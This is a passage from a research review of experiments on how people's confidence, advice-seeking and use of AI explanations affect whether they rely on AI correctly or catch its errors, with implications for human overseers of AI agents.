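Pescetelli and colleagues also measured how closely each person's asking followed their confidence. Their score, an area like AUROC2, is the chance that a person was less confident on a random trial where they asked than on a random trial where they did not. Overseers may ask about the wrong cases because their confidence doesn't track their mistakes or because they ignore it when deciding whether to ask, and this score helps distinguish the two. Better explanations might help when confidence is inaccurate, but someone who ignores their confidence probably needs a rule or some practice.

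### Does confidence lead people to ask?

People are usually less confident on harder cases, so it is hard to show that low confidence itself makes them seek information. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (Desender, Boldt and Yeung, 2018) separated confidence from difficulty by giving people either weak evidence or strong but variable evidence, matched so that they were right equally often. When the evidence was variable, people were less confident and more often chose to see more evidence before answering. The experiment had only 20 participants, but a preregistered replication with 50 found the same thing.

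In a follow-up by Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, people judged whether eight coloured shapes were on average more red or more blue, and could then give up 1 point to see an easier version. They won 5 points for a right final answer and lost 5 for a wrong one. A right answer was therefore worth 10 points more than a wrong one, so a second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

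Confidence predicted requests for a second look even after the researchers accounted for difficulty, accuracy and speed. They also trained a program to recognise high and low confidence from brain recordings on trials where people could not ask. On other trials, it used brain activity from after the first answer to predict whether people would ask. The behavioural evidence is weaker than in the 2018 study. Only 15 people remained in the analysis, and confidence did not differ between the two conditions that were meant to differ only in confidence.

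People asked for help on 43% of trials on average, but one person asked on 2% and another on 94%. How often they asked did not correlate significantly with their accuracy or confidence, although with so few people, the study could have detected only a strong correlation. Some probably wasted points by asking too often, while others probably passed up help that would have raised their scores.

Pescetelli and colleagues found a similar pattern with advice. People asked about 80% of the time when they were least confident and never when they were most confident. They asked more often when their first answer was wrong. Task difficulty made no further difference once the researchers accounted for confidence. But individuals asked on anywhere from 1% to 79% of trials. The score for how closely asking followed confidence averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.41, which is worse than chance, to 0.97. People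 whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones also followed their confidence more closely when deciding whether to ask (a correlation of 0.67). The correlation held when the researchers took the two scores from different blocks of trials, so chance fluctuations in the same data cannot explain it.

Whether an overseer asks for advice is a poor substitute for a confidence rating. On average, people's confidence was below their own median in 78% of the cases where they requested advice, but above it in only 59% of the cases where they declined. An organisation that records only requests for advice will therefore know little about how confident its overseers were in the other cases.

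If people decide whether to ask for information based on how confident they are, misplaced confidence should make them ask too much or too little. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* sets out this prediction and notes that little evidence tests it directly. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people made diagnostic decisions about disease scenarios and could ask for more information. Those given a short piece of knowledge asked less often than those given none, by 15 percentage points, and less often than those given a long piece, by 22 points. The groups given no knowledge and long knowledge did not differ significantly. A two-sentence explanation from an AI agent might likewise discourage an overseer from asking without telling them enough to decide alone.

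### What people do with the answer

Asking at the right time helps little if the overseer then ignores the reply. In the dot experiment, the adviser's accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than the participants', but when free advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched only 32% of the time. For the quarter of answers they were least confident in, they switched 54% of the time, although those answers were close to guesses and they should nearly always have taken the advice.

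Participants also adjusted their confidence in the wrong way. Conflicting advice lowered it most when they had been confident, but if people treat confidence as a probability, such advice should change it most when they were unsure to begin with. Many either ignored the advice completely or switched to the other answer with almost no confidence in it. Participants followed advice more closely when they had paid for it, even though the adviser was equally good either way.

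Trusting an AI that agrees can do as much harm as ignoring one that disagrees. For some questions, Gor and colleagues had each trivia team agree on an answer before seeing the suggestions of its two AI teammates. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence was almost no help in such disagreements, since picking the more confident side did about as well as chance.

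Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, compared people's use of advice with the best possible use. Participants estimated the direction of moving dots, stated the probability that they were within 10 degrees, and then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence before giving a final answer. The researchers calculated the best final answer for each trial from everything the participant could have known by then. Advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51% in their first experiment. The best use of advice would have added another 4 percentage points when the adviser was exactly as accurate as the participant, and another 12 when the adviser was right 20 percentage points more often. People gave the adviser's estimate an average weight of 0.36, but the right weight for an equally accurate adviser was 0.5. They also gave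 more weight to advisers that generally reported higher confidence, whether or not they were more accurate.

Zonca and colleagues found that people with better metacognitive sensitivity and less overconfidence came closer to the best use of advice. The link with sensitivity held even after controlling for skill at the task. The third of participants who used advice best improved by 13 percentage points on average, while the third who used it worst improved by no more than 2 points with most advisers. The researchers formed these groups by how well people used advice, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how much metacognition helps. The link with sensitivity is better evidence, but it is only a correlation.

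Their second experiment comes closer to testing whether giving people information about themselves helps. Before each block, the researchers told 43 new participants how accurate and how confident they and the adviser had been, and how well each one's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The gap between participants' confidence and accuracy was 16 percentage points, compared with 23 in the first experiment. Participants still gave advice a weight of only 0.35, and their use of it was not significantly closer to optimal.

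## Experiments with explanations of a model's general logic

In Zonca and colleagues' second experiment, people learned how accurate and how confident they had been, but this hardly improved their use of advice. An explanation of an AI system gives people information about the system rather than themselves, but it could still improve their self-knowledge, because they may compare the system's reasoning with their own and notice something they had overlooked. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, Moritz von Zahn and colleagues test this idea in two experiments with people who work in the relevant field.

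The researchers used global explanations, which show how a model treats each kind of information in general, rather than local explanations, which show why it gave one particular answer. Suppose a loan officer learns that an AI system gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she has mostly ignored. She may suspect that she misjudges new clients and leave more of those decisions to the system.

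### Estate agents pricing apartments

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents each predicted the listing prices of four apartments in major German cities from eight characteristics, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the real listing price, and the ten agents with the most accurate predictions won €50 each.

For each apartment, the agents could use their own prediction or that of an AI, which was trained on over 8,000 other listings and used the same eight characteristics. They could not see the AI's price before choosing or change their minds afterwards, and the researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was. Agents had to price every apartment themselves, so choosing the AI's prediction saved no time.

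Beforehand, everyone saw the AI's predictions for three example apartments, without the real prices. A randomly selected group also saw charts showing how the predicted price changed with each characteristic. For instance, the chart for year of construction was U-shaped because the AI predicted higher prices for very old and very new buildings and lower prices for buildings from the 1960s. All the agents then estimated how often they and the AI would be accurate.

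| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' confidence in their own accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Agents' actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Signed gap, in points | +43.3 | +29.3 |
| Accuracy that agents expected of the AI | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments the agents kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on apartments handed to the AI | €130,366 | €91,992 |
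| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanation lowered the agents' confidence in themselves, which reduced their overconfidence by about a third. It had no statistically significant effect on their own accuracy or on the accuracy they expected of the AI. Since the agents lost confidence in themselves but not in the AI, they apparently did not conclude that pricing apartments was hard for everyone.

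They also seem to have become better at choosing which apartments to keep, because their average error on those fell by 39%. Most of the extra handovers were apartments in Munich (up 37 percentage points) and Berlin (up 31). The charts showed that location in these cities had a large and variable effect on the predicted price, and the researchers suggest that agents took this to mean that such apartments are hard to price. Apartments in Munich are also expensive, so the same percentage error is larger in euros, and handing them over may account for a good part of the improvement.

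On its own, the AI had an average error of €113,524 over all the apartments, compared with €183,929 for agents and AI together after the explanation. An agent with no self-knowledge who let the AI price every apartment would have beaten the typical agent who had studied the charts. Choosing perfectly between agent and AI for each apartment would have reduced the error only to €92,450. When the AI is this much better than the person, almost anything that makes people less sure of themselves will improve the result, so the lower overall error is weak evidence that agents knew which cases to doubt.

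### Choosing without seeing the apartment

The agents' errors might also have fallen because the charts taught them to price apartments better. To test this, the researchers had each agent decide blind whether to keep one of the four apartments, before seeing any of its characteristics, so the agent could not pick out an apartment it would misprice. If the charts had improved the agents' pricing, their errors on apartments they kept blind should have fallen too.

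They did not. The table shows how the average error on apartments that agents kept differed from the error of agents who had no explanation and saw the apartment before choosing. The figures come from a regression that adjusts for the agents' age, experience and similar differences.

| Apartments the agents kept | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the characteristics | (baseline) | €174,000 lower |
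| Blind | €139,000 lower | €138,000 lower |

For apartments kept blind, this explanation changed the average error by less than €1,000. The researchers conclude that the explanation helped agents choose which apartments to price but did not make them better at pricing.

Surprisingly, agents without an explanation made larger errors on apartments they had chosen to keep than on apartments they had kept blind, so their choices seem to have been worse than random. Agents who saw the charts did about €35,000 better on apartments they had chosen than on those they had kept blind. The explanation may therefore have mostly stopped agents from keeping the wrong apartments, and left them choosing only a little better than chance. These comparisons are rough because they rest on 316 predictions with very large errors, and the €139,000 difference is only marginally significant.

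The researchers also looked for other signs of learning. Agents who saw the charts gave the eight characteristics about the same weight in their own pricing as agents who did not. More surprisingly, they held the same beliefs about how the AI weighed the characteristics and were no better at guessing the AI's price. The charts changed the agents' opinion of themselves without measurably changing their skill or their knowledge of the AI's logic.

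### How much of the effect came through confidence

The researchers also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the explanation's effect came from improving agents' calibration, which might in turn change what they handed over. They estimated that calibration accounted for 23% of the increase in handovers and 38% of the fall in error on the apartments that agents kept, but none of the change in the AI's error on the apartments it received.

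Trust in the AI was at least as important for the number of handovers. The explanation raised agents' trust by almost one point on a seven-point scale, and this accounted for 31% of the increase in handovers but not for the better choice of apartments. An explanation can therefore make people defer more for reasons unrelated to knowing their own limits.

These percentages are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 38% figure runs from 21% to 133%, and a value above 100% would mean that the effect of better calibration was larger than the total effect, with something else partly offsetting it. The researchers could randomise who saw the explanation, but not how confident each agent then felt. Agents who found the charts confusing might have rated themselves lower and also handed over more, without one causing the other.

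### Finance workers judging loans

Each estate agent gave one confidence rating for the whole task, which cannot show whether agents doubted the right apartments. The second experiment, in April 2025, collected a rating for every case. The researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance and analysed data from the 152 who had paid attention. Participants used six facts about each borrower and loan to predict whether borrowers on an online lending platform had repaid their loans. They knew that half of the loans had ended in default. For each of 30 loans, five of them blind, they rated their own chance of being right and the AI's, and decided whether to hand the prediction over to the AI.

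The main effects were similar to those for the estate agents, but smaller. The gap between expected and actual accuracy fell from 11.8 to 4.2 points, handovers rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of correct final predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. According to the mediation analysis, the changes in confidence accounted for nearly all of the extra handovers and 57% of the gain in accuracy.

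To see whether people doubted the right loans, the researchers classed a loan as easier if at least 70% of an earlier group had judged it correctly without help.

| | Easier loans | Harder loans | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 80.5% | 46.2% | 34.3 |
| Confidence without explanation | 69.8% | 67.5% | 2.3 |
| Confidence with explanation | 66.2% | 61.0% | 5.2 |

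Without an explanation, the finance workers were almost as confident about the harder loans as about the easier ones. The explanation more than doubled the gap in confidence, but that gap was still less than a sixth of the gap in accuracy.

The explanation lowered confidence by 6.5 points on the harder loans and 3.6 on the easier ones. A general warning about overconfidence would probably have lowered it by about the same amount on both, so the 2.9-point difference is the best evidence in either experiment that an explanation does more than make people cautious. The difference is statistically significant, but the drop on the easier loans, where people had no reason to become less confident, was more than half as large as the drop on the harder ones.

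The signed gap hides this because the errors on the two kinds of loan partly cancel. Measured against the earlier group's accuracy, people without an explanation were 21 points overconfident on the harder loans and 11 points underconfident on the easier ones. With the explanation, they were 15 points overconfident and 14 points underconfident. The signed gap for all the loans together halves, from about 12 points to 6, but the average error, ignoring direction, falls only from about 18 points to 15. The abstract of an earlier version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* notes that explanations may lower people's confidence even when they perform well. Here that did little harm, because the explanation led people to hand over significantly more of the harder loans but not significantly more of the easier ones.

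Comparing confidence on easier and harder loans does not fully measure metacognitive sensitivity, because it relates each person's confidence to other people's success, not to whether that person was right. The harder loans were also an unusually severe test, because it is difficult to feel unsure when the evidence points clearly to the wrong answer. The earlier group did worse on these loans than the 50% expected from guessing, so many of the borrowers must have looked reliable and then defaulted, or looked unreliable and then repaid.

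### When the AI reasons differently

The researchers expected an explanation to lower a person's confidence if the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own, and to raise it if the two agreed. After the explanation, they asked the finance workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the AI made predictions in a similar way to them. The average rating was 4.9, so many of the workers thought the AI reasoned much as they did.

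Only the people who answered 5 or less became less confident, and their confidence fell more on the harder loans. Those who answered 6 or 7 hardly changed, apart from a small, marginally significant rise in confidence on the easier loans. People gained little confidence from learning that the AI agreed with them, but lost confidence when they learned that it did not.

This result is weaker than the main ones, because the researchers did not control who perceived a difference. They compared each subgroup with everyone who had seen no explanation. If people who doubt their own judgement also tend to say that the AI works differently from them, the group that reported low similarity would have been less confident even without the charts. It would have been safer to compare them with people who gave equally low answers without an explanation.

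If the pattern is real, it could either help or harm oversight. In the apartment experiment, the AI was far more accurate than the agents, so a difference between its logic and theirs usually meant that they had missed something. The researchers point out that an explanation based on a misleading pattern in the AI's data could lower people's confidence without good reason. They did not test this case, which matters most to an overseer, whose job includes noticing when the AI's logic is wrong. If the office manager learns that the AI agent identifies duplicate customers by email address alone, while she would have checked names as well, she should doubt the agent rather than herself.

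Explanations of individual predictions may affect people differently. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes earlier work by some of the same researchers in which people changed their view of a task only when such explanations confirmed what they already believed. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested these explanations in a setting closer to oversight, because people saw the AI's prediction and could overrule it. Factory workers at Siemens inspected pictures of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score for each picture, and one group also saw a heatmap of the areas behind that score.

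| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps helped the factory workers tell good predictions from bad ones. A worker can compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product. The radiologists became more accurate overall, but they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. An overseer who responded like the radiologists would approve more bad proposals after reading an explanation, even if their overall accuracy improved.

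### How self-assessment affects reliance

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the link between people's self-assessment and their reliance on AI more directly, in three studies. The first related the accuracy of people's self-confidence to how appropriately they relied on an AI, and concluded that improving this accuracy matters for appropriate reliance. The second tested three ways of calibrating self-confidence. The third added calibration to decisions made with an AI and found both benefits and limitations. *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) describes the approach as showing people how their past confidence compared with their accuracy. This feedback requires no explanation of the AI, so an explanation should improve calibration at least as much as the feedback does before anyone credits it with teaching something.

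In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than others did, and so missed good advice. Explanations that showed the logical units behind the AI's advice improved neither people's self-assessment nor their reliance. In the same experiment, a tutorial that gave people the correct answers and explained why their own choices were wrong did improve their self-assessment.

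The better self-assessment had uneven effects. After the tutorial, people who had overestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately, following it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. People who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse. He and colleagues suggest that these people discovered how good they were and began to feel superior to the AI. Averaged over everyone, the gains in reliance and performance were not statistically significant. To know when to follow advice, people need to judge the adviser's ability as well as their own.

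Spitzer and Holstein measured people's opinion of their general ability separately from their opinion of their ability on each case. In their experiment, 240 people predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, or left the prediction to an AI that was right 77% of the time. Before starting, they rated their own ability and the AI's in general. They then rated how well suited they and the AI were to each case. Some people could also look at charts of how income varied with age, education and other characteristics, some at charts of the AI's accuracy for different kinds of people, and some at both.

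People who rated themselves highly in general also rated themselves highly on individual cases, and none of the charts weakened this link. When people felt less capable than usual on a case, they were more likely to hand it over to the AI, especially if they had seen only one of the two kinds of chart. But the charts did not significantly change how often the final answers were right. People did worse on cases where they rated themselves above their usual level, perhaps because they kept these cases instead of handing them to an AI that was usually right.

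Answers to the question "how well are you suited to solve this task?" are not probabilities, so they cannot show whether people were overconfident.

### People who delegate badly

Even a good rule for delegating cases helps little if people cannot tell which cases they will get wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using a task of sorting images into categories such as breeds of dog. The rule they had in mind, described in their working paper, is to do the task if you are certain of the answer and delegate it otherwise.

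People working alone on 100 images were right 71.7% of the time, and the AI was right 77%. People who could hand images to the AI reached 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone. Perfect use of both would have given 89.9% accuracy.

In a follow-up, 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which images to delegate, another was advised to delegate every image they rated below 4, and for a third group the computer delegated those images automatically.

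| | Images delegated | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People followed the rule when they knew it, so reluctance to use the AI was not the main problem. But more than doubling the handovers raised accuracy by less than three points, to about the level of the AI alone. The researchers blame poor self-knowledge. Average certainty rose with accuracy on images that at least 70% of people could classify, but not on the 41 harder images.

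The evidence for poor self-knowledge is less clear than this suggests. When people chose freely and kept an image, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest certainty and 87% at the highest, so their ratings did separate good judgements from bad ones over the whole set. The failure was among images that most people found hard, where certainty was a poor guide to how hard each one was. In another experiment, with 289 people, feedback did not improve delegation. Those who saw the right answer after every image handed over about as many images as those who did not (12.4% and 12.0%), and were no more accurate.

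### When the unsure person is the overseer

In these delegation experiments, people who felt unsure handed the case to the AI. An unsure overseer often needs to avoid deferring to the agent, because deferring means approving its proposal. If overseers responded to an explanation as the estate agents did, by doubting themselves and delegating more, they would approve more proposals they did not understand.

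Fügener and colleagues argue that delegating when unsure cannot hurt, because someone who would have got a case wrong loses nothing by passing it on. That is true if the person and the AI are the only choices and a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it, but an overseer has other choices, such as asking a colleague.

An office manager who cannot judge a deletion should approve it only if the agent's record is good enough to justify the risk. The estate agents did not have to make a similar judgment, because the AI was much better than they were and nobody else was available.

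The experiments show that global explanations can lower excessive confidence and slightly sharpen people's sense of which cases are hard. They cannot show that people would then ask for help or refuse to approve, which an overseer also needs to do when unsure. A suitable experiment would show participants the AI's proposal, let them ask someone else for a small fee, and penalize wrong approvals heavily.

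Fügener and colleagues did test deference in the direction that oversight requires, with the AI handing images to people. The AI handed over any image for which its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The researchers paired it afterwards with each of 146 people who had classified all the images. The pairs averaged 87.0% accuracy, close to the best possible 89.9%, and only three did worse than the AI alone. When the researchers blurred the images, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's to 48%, but pairs using the same kind of rule still reached about 63%.

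This worked because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well. On the original images, its confidence implied an accuracy of about 77%, and its actual accuracy was 77%. The people did not need to know their own limits, since they only had to classify the images they received.

The arrangement has a serious gap as a form of oversight, because nobody checks the images on which the AI is confident and wrong. It also sends people the images that are hard for the AI. If those are also hard for people, overseers will mostly see the kind of case in which the certainty ratings were least informative.

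## Experiments with written explanations from language models

A language model can explain a chart or heatmap in fluent prose and answer follow-up questions, so readers don't have to interpret it on their own. This could help an overseer who doesn't know which parts of a chart matter, but easy-to-read text could also make them overestimate their understanding. Experiments have found evidence of both effects.

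### Solving problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each problem appeared beside a chat window running the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants had to send the AI at least one message per problem, with no upper limit. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

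Participants averaged about 13 right answers, roughly three more than an earlier sample that had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which, unlike the first, had its own comparison group without AI. They also promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the errors.

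People often overestimate themselves without AI too. On tests like this, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect, which some think is partly a statistical artefact. Among people using ChatGPT, this pattern disappeared and participants generally overestimated themselves. Participants who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, but it should worry organisations that choose overseers for their technical knowledge.

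According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants rarely sent more than one message per problem. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer, which the interface's copy button made easy. Many may have learned little from the AI's reasoning because they barely engaged with it.

The study cannot show whether the AI's written reasoning caused the overestimation, because everyone who used ChatGPT could see both its answers and its reasoning. The estimates were also of scores achieved with the AI's help. An overseer who overrates decisions made with an AI's help will approve too much, but may still have a fair idea of how well they would do alone.

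### Longer explanations and higher confidence

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on AI and self-assessment, including experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) with 301 participants. People who read longer explanations from a language model became more confident in its answers, but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If confidence rises equally for right and wrong answers, AUROC2 does not change.

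Koch suggests that readers may also rate their own understanding more highly, since it is hard to tell whether you understood an explanation or just found it easy to read. This is plausible, but Koch's summary of the experiments only covers people's confidence in the AI.

*Beyond Accuracy*, discussed below and also co-written by Steyvers, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments. When a model's explanations conveyed its uncertainty well, people could more accurately identify which of its answers were likely to be right. The two accounts are compatible because a well-placed "I'm not sure" helps readers judge whether an answer is right, while the length of an explanation does not.

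Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. People answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. The explanation was text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in half the experiment and a heatmap from a different model in the other half.

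| When people answered | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate without making them more confident. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. These averages combine text explanations and heatmaps, so they don't show the effect of text alone. Also, no group answered a third time without an explanation, so people may have grown more confident just from seeing the same puzzle again.

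In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues split 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten hard puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. They measured the recovery rate, meaning how often people rejected a wrong answer from the AI and found the right one themselves. It was 16.2% for people who read Claude's explanations and 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer.

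That gap fell just short of statistical significance, and the two kinds of support came from different models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. But people working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and readers of the explanations did worse than that on puzzles the AI got wrong, perhaps because the explanations led some of them to abandon a right answer, or perhaps because those puzzles were harder.

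### What text adds to the numbers

AI systems' explanations often put into words what a chart already shows. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the words add anything. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, told to act as readers with a limited background in statistics, so the results are about AI overseers and only suggest what people might do.

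The judges saw a program's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use and estimated whether each one was off by under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or more. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some saw Shapley values, as people did in the lending study, or statistics on the program's past errors. Some also read a short explanation that GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 wrote from this material.

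The paper measures the link between confidence and accuracy with Somers' D. The last column of the table gives this as AUROC2, which is Somers' D plus 1, divided by 2.

| What the judge saw besides the forecast and its inputs | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.8% | 3.46 | 3.14 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 38.3% | 3.49 | 3.30 | 0.41 |
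| Past errors | 39.2% | 3.48 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| Shapley values and past errors | 41.7% | 3.83 | 3.80 | 0.49 |
| Both, plus a written explanation | 39.2% | 3.90 | 3.94 | 0.52 |

The judges' confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90, which Lukassen and colleagues describe as overconfidence. Most of the increase came from the numbers, which had already raised confidence to 3.83 before any text appeared.

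Confidence in right answers rose even more, from 3.14 to 3.94. With no extra information, the judges were more confident when they were wrong. With all the information, including the text, their confidence was about as good as chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the statistical model, only the condition with the text had a significantly better link between confidence and accuracy than the condition with no extra information. But the table shows that most of that improvement, too, came before the text was added. The judges with the most information also chose 4 out of 5 for about 90% of their ratings, so their confidence could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

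The task was a poor test of self-knowledge in any case, because the judges had so little skill that they made few sound judgements to recognise. A judge who always chose "5–15%" would have been right 48% of the time, which is a higher accuracy than in any row of the table.

A second experiment compared real explanations with placebo explanations, which the models had written about a different week's forecast. Average confidence was 3.81 without text, 3.90 with a placebo and 3.95 with the real explanation, while accuracy was about the same in all three conditions. The researchers conclude that confidence responds to the presence of text and not to its content. The evidence for this is limited, since the placebo's effect was only marginally significant. Still, the placebo raised confidence by more than half as much as the real explanation did.

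The text did look useful in one experiment, which asked judges how the forecast would change if the most influential inputs changed. Accuracy was 57.9% with the text and 53.3% without it, a difference that could be chance. But the judges' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely with the text. Judges who had it were right 24% of the time at confidence 3, 63% at 4 and 71% at 5, compared with 41%, 56% and 56% for judges without it. AUROC2 was 0.63 with the text and 0.54 without, and one of the paper's two tests of this difference is significant while the other is not. The judges had some skill at this task, and the text described how the inputs move the forecast, which is what the question asked about.

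Lukassen and colleagues also tested whether the explanations still had an effect after they were removed. Judges studied five worked examples, with or without written explanations, and then assessed a new forecast that had no explanation. Accuracy was 40.5% after examples with explanations and 36.4% after examples without them, not a significant difference, and average confidence was 3.57 in both conditions. So the explanations probably taught the judges little that they could use later, but they did not inflate the judges' later confidence either.

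### Missing a specific weakness

Overseers often need to notice when a system is working outside the conditions it can handle. In the last experiment of *Quality Without Usefulness*, the researchers replaced a household's recent electricity use with values that made no sense for the season, such as extremely low use in winter. They then ran the forecasting program on these values and asked the judges whether its forecast was reliable.

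| | Without a written explanation | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecasts that judges called reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Distorted forecasts that judges called unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The judges missed most of the distorted forecasts even without an explanation, and reading one halved the number they caught. The explanations correctly described how the program had reached its forecasts but didn't mention that the inputs were absurd, so their smooth prose gave readers one more reason to believe an unreliable forecast.

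The judges were almost as confident about the distorted forecasts as about the normal ones, and among the distorted forecasts, their more confident judgements were more often wrong. If an office manager relied on such a judge to check an agent's deletions, the judge would answer "reliable" with about the same confidence whether or not the agent had read the wrong database.

### Explanations that helped people catch errors

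The strongest evidence in favour of written explanations comes from the same paper as the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. By design, each person saw six right answers and four wrong ones. One group of 20 saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw either ChatGPT-5's explanations, explanations by human experts, or ChatGPT-5's probability for each option.

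| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made people agree more often with the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Explanations that only reassured people would have made them follow the AI more often in both cases, so ChatGPT-5's must have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The people who saw these explanations were the only group to do better than the AI's own 60% accuracy.

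The improvement in recovery depends on few cases. With 20 people and four wrong answers each, 47.5% is 38 corrections out of 80, and 27.5% is 22. The paper prints identical test results for recovery and accuracy, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear how firmly the data support the difference in recovery. The gain in overall accuracy is large, and it was significant against all three other groups in follow-up tests. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

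These results are about people's answers, not their confidence. Someone can correct an error without having a good sense of how often they are right. But a person has to doubt the AI's answer before replacing it, so a higher recovery rate is indirect evidence that people's doubts better matched the AI's errors.

People's ratings of their own understanding would have been a poor guide to which explanations worked. Readers of the AI's explanations rated their understanding at 4.40 out of 5 on the LSAT questions and 4.10 on the visual puzzles, even though the explanations gave no measurable benefit on the puzzles.

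### Borrowed confidence

An overseer's certainty can come from the AI. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped working with it, when it could no longer help them judge correctly.

People do well to borrow an AI's confidence if the AI is usually right when it sounds sure and often wrong when it doesn't. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much this link between confidence and accuracy matters. They showed 110 people clouds of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. People answered and rated their confidence, then saw an AI's answer with its confidence, and could change their minds. After each of the 100 trials they saw the correct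 answer, so they could learn how far to trust the AI.

Each person worked with one of five AI assistants. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The fifth was right 55% of the time, but its confidence separated them nearly perfectly.

Li and Steyvers also derive how well an ideal decision-maker would do. This person uses the AI's stated confidence to work out how likely it is to be right, and follows it whenever that chance is higher than their own. Suppose the person is right 55% of the time and equally unsure of every case. Out of 100 cases, the best of the 66% assistants is right on 66. Based on its confidence, the person follows it on 63.6 of those and on only about two of its mistakes. They answer the other 34.2 cases alone and get 18.8 right, for a total of about 82 correct answers. The last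 column of the table comes from the same formula.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC2 | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People came close to the ideal and sometimes slightly beat it, probably because the simplified formula ignores that they were surer of some cases than others. The assistant that was right 55% of the time helped them more than one that was right 66% of the time but whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

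The task involved no explanations, and the published results cover accuracy, not how closely people's own confidence followed the AI's. But they show that people can use an AI's confidence well when it is informative and they get regular feedback.

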